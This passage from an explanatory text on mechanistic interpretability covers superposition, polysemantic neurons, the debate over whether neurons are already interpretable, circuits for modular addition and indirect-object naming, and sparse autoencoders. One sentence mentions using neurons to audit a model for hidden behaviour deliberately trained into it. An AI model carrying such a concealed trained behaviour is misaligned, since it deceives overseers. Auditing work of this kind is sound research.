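Other neurons were much harder to label. The best known is number 55 in layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded from the visualisations that it responds to a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, "not some subtle shared feature".

A polysemantic neuron like this one makes circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that an analyst can't consider separately. If a decision depended on that weight, no one could tell from the weight alone which of the 25 had affected the decision.

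The car circuit suggested how such neurons arise. Olah and colleagues expected the layer after mixed4c to have a clean car detector too. Instead, the car signal from mixed4c went to a set of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. InceptionV1 has many dog neurons because about a hundred of its categories are dog breeds. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, a later layer could in principle distinguish the two signals. The network would then save neurons by storing the car feature in ones it already had. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and the car circuit became the standard example of it.

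### More features than dimensions

The activations of a layer with n neurons form a vector with n coordinates. If every feature has its own direction and all the directions are perpendicular, the layer can represent only n features. Superposition allows more than n features by letting the directions be slightly off perpendicular.

Take two neurons and three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

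A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, a later neuron multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, adds up the products and applies ReLU.

| Features present | Activations | Readout for A | Readout for B | Readout for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
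| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because its overlap with the others is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000. If each is present in half the inputs, two or more coincide half the time, and the arrangement is useless. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C, so no single label fits it.

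Large layers have far more room for this. A space with 1,000 dimensions fits only 1,000 perpendicular directions, but it fits at least 20,000 if any two may overlap by up to 0.2 (where identical directions overlap by 1). With 2,000 dimensions and the same limit on overlap, at least 400 million fit.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements. Their toy networks had to compress a long list of feature values into a shorter vector and then reconstruct the list with a ReLU. When most features were usually present, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them than the vector had dimensions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the ReLU suppresses the interference but also shrinks the true values somewhat. They also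 show that, with two features in one dimension, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare enough, while a linear readout always misses at least half of each feature's variation.

Toy models show that networks can use superposition when given a list of rare features, but not that InceptionV1 or a language model does. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove it either. If two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each of the two neurons responds to both features, even though the directions are perpendicular and the features fit without superposition. Some of the evidence from toy models has also weakened. One model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared without the mixing.

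Even so, most of the field accepted that neurons mixed too many features to study directly. Researchers began training second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the features, and studied those features instead of the neurons.

### Cammarata's reversal

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 article, announced in October 2026 that he no longer believed its most influential finding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis, he argues that he and Olah misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

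Cammarata argues that if the network had stored the car feature in the dog neurons for later use, some later neuron would have to read that combination back out. He reports that "nothing reads that combination". He adds that the 2020 article showed no other circuit like the car circuit, that he never saw another, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another.

The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team now think the dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. The team reached this conclusion by tracing and ablating the circuit with the help of AI agents. The old visualisations showed dogs because the training data contain so many of them that the optimisation drifted towards dogs. On this account, cars and dogs seen from the front activate the neurons for the same reason, and the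 signal then passes to separate circuits for cars and dogs.

The cat and car neuron also got a new label. According to 高, the team kept the visualisation closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it most. They found that the neuron responds to V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat, and that round objects such as balls and wheels suppress it. This explains the fronts of cars and the pointed faces of cats, but it is less obvious how it explains the cat legs.

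People arrived at both labels by looking at pictures, but the labels lead to different predictions. If the neuron responds to cats and cars separately, a jet of water should not activate it, but the team reports that it does. An expert who testified about this neuron in 2021 would have cited the most careful work available and told the court that its two roles had nothing in common. If Cammarata is right, that testimony would have been wrong and would have led the court to look for the wrong kind of error.

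Cammarata blames the untidiness of InceptionV1's later layers on its architecture and on weak tools. At first, the team could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He has since trained a version of the same size, on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed for different reasons. He finds 99 to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones have separate neurons for specific kinds.

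This bears directly on superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated things in the same neuron. 高 reports a more drastic test of this prediction, in which the team cut layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier detectors for different angles.

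These results are good evidence that a vision model can be much easier to interpret than InceptionV1 seemed to be. They are weaker evidence about superposition in general, because deciding what counts as related to a concept as broad as "curves and rings" takes a lot of judgement.

### Neurons in language models

People care more about language models, but early results there were poor. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 his project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. That same year, an Anthropic study scored neurons in a small model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0.

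His preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, are very different. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", because they can have different roles. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers give only a rough idea, because they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as a single thing.

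He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalisation. As training goes on, a neuron's role spreads to related things, the way a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected the sound "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sound at all. Someone who saw only the end result would think it arbitrary.

A chain of associations can link almost any two things once someone knows which two to link. The idea is therefore informative only if a researcher can observe the intermediate steps during training, as Cammarata says he has, or if the resulting description predicts new activations. Otherwise it has the same problem as the saliency maps of untrained networks. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such findings with a 2009 experiment in which researchers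 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparent signs of social emotion. They argue that interpretability findings should have to beat explicit alternatives, because several popular methods, including some causal ones, yield plausible explanations even for random networks.

Goodfire published a more formal companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran three kinds of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs.

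First, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So the model's prediction for any one token depends mostly on a small fraction of its neurons.

They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by circuit, that is, by which earlier components caused them and which later ones used the result. Most neurons had one such role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This is a better criterion than whether the texts look alike, because it depends on what the model does with the neuron. The paper includes baselines with random directions, which are the right comparison because if random directions sorted into roles just as neatly, the neatness would come from the method.

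In the third test, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. A judge model given the description was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. Random text is an easy comparison, though, since a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing. The simulation test is harder. It predicts the neuron's activations token by token from the description alone, then puts them into the model in place of the real ones. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the best possible repair. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

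Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. An explanation that cited it as "the Colorado neuron" would be right except in the rare case where the tornado role determined the decision. Similarly, the 92.2% of weak activations matter little on average, but a close decision could still depend on them, so an analyst would have to repeat the ablation on the decision under review.

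Researchers outside Goodfire have reached partly similar results. In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic to someone who only studies its inputs, even though it adds the same name in both cases. An automatic description of its inputs didn't mention "John".

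In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden.

### What the critics replied

Cammarata's essay prompted debate well beyond the field. MIT Technology Review covered it on 19 October, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the article. One researcher called the essay a major moment in the history of science. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center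 estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone can label most of a machine's parts without knowing how it does most of what it does. A label like "Colorado" describes when a neuron is active, but explaining a particular answer requires knowing how thousands of such neurons combine.

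The most detailed criticism so far concerns the number of neurons involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models. They allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has so many more neurons. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, though in one of them by only 40%.

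They also found that Goodfire's figure made the model look somewhat sparser than it was. Goodfire had left one MLP untouched, the "shared expert" that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If they ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but the group had not yet checked this on Goodfire's model. These results don't refute the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which the group plans to test separately.

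This research has attracted commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. The models in these studies are all open, so anyone can repeat the measurements. That is harder with the closed models that many people use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the companies knows whether the methods work on closed models, but expects that at least some of the methods do.

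### The model's own parts

Whether neurons are readable matters a great deal to someone who has to explain a decision. An explanation based on a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool describes the features of a second network that only approximates the original. The expert must then show that the second network behaves like the original, including on the input in question. High scores on standard tests don't prove this. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

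A neuron is part of the system that made the decision. If an expert tells a court that neuron 2760 in layer 28 added the name "John", the opposing expert can open the same weights, find that neuron and switch it off. Neither expert has to train anything first or accept the other's choice of tool. This helps with the first requirement, because the explanation describes the computation itself and not an approximation of it, and with the fourth, because both experts start from the same list of parts.

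They could still disagree about what the parts mean. For example, the accepted description of the cat and car neuron changed from two unrelated categories to a single shape, even though the neuron's number and weights stayed the same. A careful expert would therefore report what the neuron did and which tests its label had passed, and treat the label as open to correction.

The last requirement is the furthest from being met. The largest Gemma model uses about 286,000 neurons to produce each token, so even perfect labels for all of them would not fit into the few sentences CK needed.

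## Two algorithms recovered from small transformers

Even perfect labels for all of a network's neurons would not explain how they combine to produce an answer. Researchers have worked out much of this for two small transformers. One only adds numbers. The other is GPT-2 small, a real language model, and the explanation covers one task involving names.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The model has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen sums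 rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. Memorisation could not explain this, so the weights had to contain a general procedure.

The researchers found it with a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers down into waves. The vectors that the model assigns to the numbers 0 to 112 consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies. In effect, the model places each number a at an angle wa on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The frequency w sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers. It equals 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so counting up to 113 leads back to the start. The model uses five such circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

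Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and full turns drop out by themselves, just as multiples of 113 should. According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and the MLP add the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last weights compare the result with every possible answer c. The logit of c is approximately a weighted sum over the five frequencies:

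logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens at all five frequencies together only when c equals a + b modulo 113.

A 12-hour clock works the same way. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The score of each answer c is cos(30° × (13 − c)). A second circle, on which each hour is 150° further round than the last, gives a second score.

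| Answer c | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

On the first circle alone, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours, 12 and 2. With both circles, the next-highest scores are for 3 and 11, and the margin grows to 1. Having several frequencies helps the network because it widens this margin.

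### Testing the formula

Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with this formula, fitting only the five coefficients αₖ. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Using it cut the loss on unseen sums to about a fifth of its original value, so the 5% that the formula left out had made the network slightly worse.

They also intervened inside the network and found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas, each based on one frequency, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy stayed the same. The output weights mainly use ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the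 4.73 expected from random guessing.

This is unusually strong evidence that an explanation matches the computation. The same analysis also showed that the procedure formed gradually between rounds 1,400 and 9,400 of training, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. An auditor who only tested answers at round 9,000 would have found no sign of the procedure.

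The identities require multiplying the two inputs' coordinates, but neurons with a ReLU don't multiply. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. Transformers with ordinary attention appeared to follow the procedure above, which the researchers named the Clock. When the researchers fixed the attention so that both numbers always had equal weight, the transformers seemed to use a different procedure, the Pizza.

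The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two. On a clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 1, of 11 and 2, and of 10 and 3 all lie on one straight line through the centre. Every other pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line too, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network can therefore read off the answer from the line's direction. This requires only averages and absolute values, both of which are easy for ReLU neurons. The resulting logit has one extra factor:

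logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10. A Pizza network with only one circle can't tell these pairs apart. When Zhong and colleagues left the network one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and the Clock network got everything right.

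Both complete networks answer every sum correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. The same was true of the lender's two networks, but that example was invented. Here, the difference arose during training from a small change in design. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task placed the numbers on clean circles. An auditor who had fully explained one network could not assume that the explanation fitted the next, even if both had the same training data.

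McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two procedures are versions of one general method. In this method, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and a few frequencies together leave only one candidate. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

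In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and examined the sums that the MLP neurons compute before the ReLU. In both networks, these sums formed the filled disc expected from the Pizza algorithm. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

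Yip and colleagues found that the Pizza label was incomplete too. The Clock formula fitted the final logits of a supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), because weaker waves at twice the main frequency compensate for pairs on opposite sides of the circle. They also explained that the MLP's neurons work like the narrow rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve, and that this area is proportional to the cosine the network needs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in networks without attention, where each neuron gives a noisy signal and the errors cancel out across the group.

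None of this work has overturned the circles or the output rule, but researchers were still disputing how the network adds the angles more than two years later. An expert in court should be cautious about figures like "95% of the variation", because *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial data from each procedure and found that the formulas for either one explained 81% of the variation in data from the other.

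Failing to find a procedure is also weak evidence that the network lacks one. Researchers long thought that networks trained on modular multiplication used a messier method, because their Fourier spectrum contained every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the spectrum becomes simple once each number is written as a power of a fixed base. The networks had turned multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so their product is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2.

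### Proving how accurate a model is

An explanation of a network can also shorten a proof of its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on an easier task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their transformers had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it and copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

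Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across 151 trained models, but takes about 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues used part of the explanation so that they only had to consider inputs with at most three different numbers. They could then prove an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average with about 34 million operations. A shorter proof, which relied more on the explanation, needed about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

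These proofs treat the unexplained parts of the network more strictly than ordinary ablation, which typically sets them to zero or to their average. A proof has to assume their worst-case values. This is a demanding version of the third requirement, because no unexplained part can reverse the result in the cases the proof counts as correct. But the proof only guarantees how many inputs the model gets right, so a refused applicant like CK would still want to know whether her case was among the exceptions.

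The worst-case assumption also makes the method hard to extend. Small unexplained errors rarely all push in the same direction, but the proof has to allow for that case, so the guarantee can quickly become worthless. For modular addition, Yip and colleagues proved that the error in their account of the MLP was at most 48 to 70% of the signal, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5%. Another bottleneck for larger models, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), is that people have had to write these proofs by hand.

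### Where a head looks and what it copies

Gross and colleagues described their attention head in two parts, which numbers it attends to and what it does with them. Elhage and colleagues introduced this division in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). If xᵢ is the vector at position i, two matrices describe everything a head does:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

output at position i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

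The matrix W_QK combines the query and key weights and determines which positions the head attends to. The model turns the resulting attention scores into proportions αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The matrix W_OV combines the value and output weights and determines what the head writes into the residual stream. An analyst can study the two matrices separately.

This made it possible to explain induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "violet spoon harbour" and later "violet" again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "spoon":

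1. At "spoon", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token before it and copies the information "violet" into the stream at "spoon".
2. At the second "violet", the induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to "spoon".
3. The induction head copies "spoon" to the current position and raises its logit.

Induction heads work even when the words don't make sense together, so researchers test for them with a repeated sequence of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised.

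### Mary, John and the drink

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these ideas to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. In over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They measured how well the model performs the task by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

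A simple way to find the answer is to list the names, cross out the one that appears twice, and give the remaining one. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that together do roughly this. The table lists them in the order information flows through the model, with the backup heads last.

| Class of heads | Active at | Mainly attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | The first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
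| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | The second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | The final "to" | The second "John" | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" and raise its logit |
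| Negative name mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Varies from head to head | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are out of action |

Oddly, the negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Induction heads normally promote the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared, but in this circuit their output points to the position of the first "John". An expert who relied on the standard description of an induction head would have misunderstood what these heads contributed.

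### Tracing the circuit backwards

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it can't show whether the head influenced the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the activations.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name is repeated.
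3. Return to the original sentence and replace one head's output with its output from the second run, but only along one route, such as the route straight to the logits. The other heads along that route keep their original activations.
4. Measure how much the logit difference changes.

They began with the route to the logits. Replacing three heads, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing two others, the negative name movers, raised it. They then repeated the procedure with the name movers' queries as the destination and found the four S-inhibition heads. From there they worked back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and finally to the previous-token heads.

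They also tested what the heads did. For instance, they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the outputs of the attention heads outside it with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about each person's role in the sentence. The circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. However, the researchers left all the MLPs in place and did not explain them. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

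Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they disabled all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads were now copying the name. The researchers suspect this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend too much on any one of them.

This seriously complicates the use of ablation. An expert who switched off the name movers and got the same answer could easily testify that these heads had played no part in it, although they had contributed the most in the original run.

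### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for a circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model. This is narrower than the general sense of the word, because it compares only performance.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task.
- **Minimality:** the circuit includes nothing irrelevant to the task.

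The need for completeness is clearest in a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. An analyst who finds only one of them will get a perfect score for faithfulness but miss half of the mechanism. The analyst can test for completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether both get worse by the same amount. In this case, removing all the components of the circuit that was found leaves that circuit empty, but the full model still produces the answer using the other copy.

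The 26 heads passed this test when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the entire logit difference of 3.56. These combinations mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. The circuit is incomplete in ways that nobody has explained. It did better on minimality, because every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference in some setting.

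They also tried a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the circuit of 26 heads. By faithfulness alone, it was the better explanation, but it did worse on completeness in the random and class-by-class tests. A court given only a single percentage for how well each explanation reproduced the model's behaviour could therefore prefer the less complete one.

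The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name, "John", a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

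### Automating the search

Finding the circuit by hand took a great deal of work. In 2023 Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, and several colleagues published an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). An analyst first has to choose a behaviour, a set of prompts with altered versions, and a measure of how much the output changes. The algorithm then goes through the model's connections:

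1. It treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges.
2. It starts at the output and works back towards the input.
3. At each edge, it replaces the activation passing along that edge with the one from the altered prompt and reruns the model.
4. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise it keeps the edge.
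5. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 connections, so this can take tens of thousands of runs. ACDC can also miss redundant circuits. If a model has two identical circuits, deleting the first makes no difference, so ACDC keeps only the second.

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced later in 2023, is much faster because it estimates the effect of every edge at once. It runs the model on the original prompt and on the altered one, then computes gradients with a single backward pass. The estimated effect of an edge is:

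effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the original activation passing along the edge, a′ is the altered activation, and ∂L/∂a is the gradient of the chosen measure L with respect to the receiving component's input along that edge. The algorithm ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

The estimate has the same weakness as a gradient-based saliency map. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too and the algorithm may discard an edge that matters. An analyst can reduce this risk by checking the estimates with real patching, which takes more runs.

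Both algorithms produce a list of connections, and someone still has to work out what those connections do. The list depends on the prompts, the measure and the threshold, so two analysts may get different lists. A small circuit that reproduces the behaviour exactly may not exist. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tested circuits in a modified model of GPT-2's size using a solver, a program that checks whether a logical claim holds in every permitted case. For a task about types of bracket, the extracted circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads. Somani concluded that at this scale researchers have to build a model they can verify, because verifying circuits found in an existing model had failed.

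### A whole network and a single behaviour

The addition network has only one task, and the explanation covers almost all of what the network does. The explanation also applies directly to individual decisions, because anyone can put two numbers into the formula, calculate the logits and compare them with the network's own. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so a second analyst could check every one.

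The explanation of GPT-2 small covers sentences built from 15 templates. The 87% figure is an average, so the circuit may account for much more or much less of the answer to a particular sentence. To find out, an investigator would have to repeat the patching on that sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that work of this kind has not proved that its findings hold when the input changes slightly. For example, when Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary", the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account had not covered.

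The names circuit does better than the addition formula on the fifth requirement, usefulness to the person concerned. Anyone can understand the reason "The model chose Mary because John had already been mentioned twice" and test it by changing the sentence. The task remains a common benchmark, partly because the answer is a single word and researchers know which heads to expect. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small sometimes gets the name wrong.

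But the task is convenient because it is so narrow, and the results may not carry over even to closely related models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, Wang and colleagues again found a small group of heads that directly affected the answer. Some of those heads did not attend to the two names, and the researchers did not work out what they did.

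## Tracing one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The names circuit describes how GPT-2 small handles one kind of sentence. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between a single prompt and the model's answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the results of applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight commercial model Anthropic had released the previous October. CK wanted to know how a system had reached her own result, and for large language models, this work comes closest to answering that kind of question.

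### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons mix several features, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, an analyst has to separate the features before tracing anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do this. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The dictionary contains many more directions than the layer has neurons, but only a few strengths should be above zero for any one token. An encoder, which is a set of weights followed by a ReLU, computes the strengths. In the simplest version, training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this quantity as small as possible:

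‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Without the penalty, many combinations of features could rebuild the same activations. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, the activations were (0.5, 0.87) when A and B were present. Strengths of 1 for A and 1 for B rebuild this exactly. So do strengths of 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The strengths add up to 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty steers training toward the first. Using the penalty assumes that the model itself uses the sparsest description, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

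Training can also reduce the penalty by making every feature's strength a little too low. Some later designs avoid this by learning a threshold for each feature, and others by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK*).

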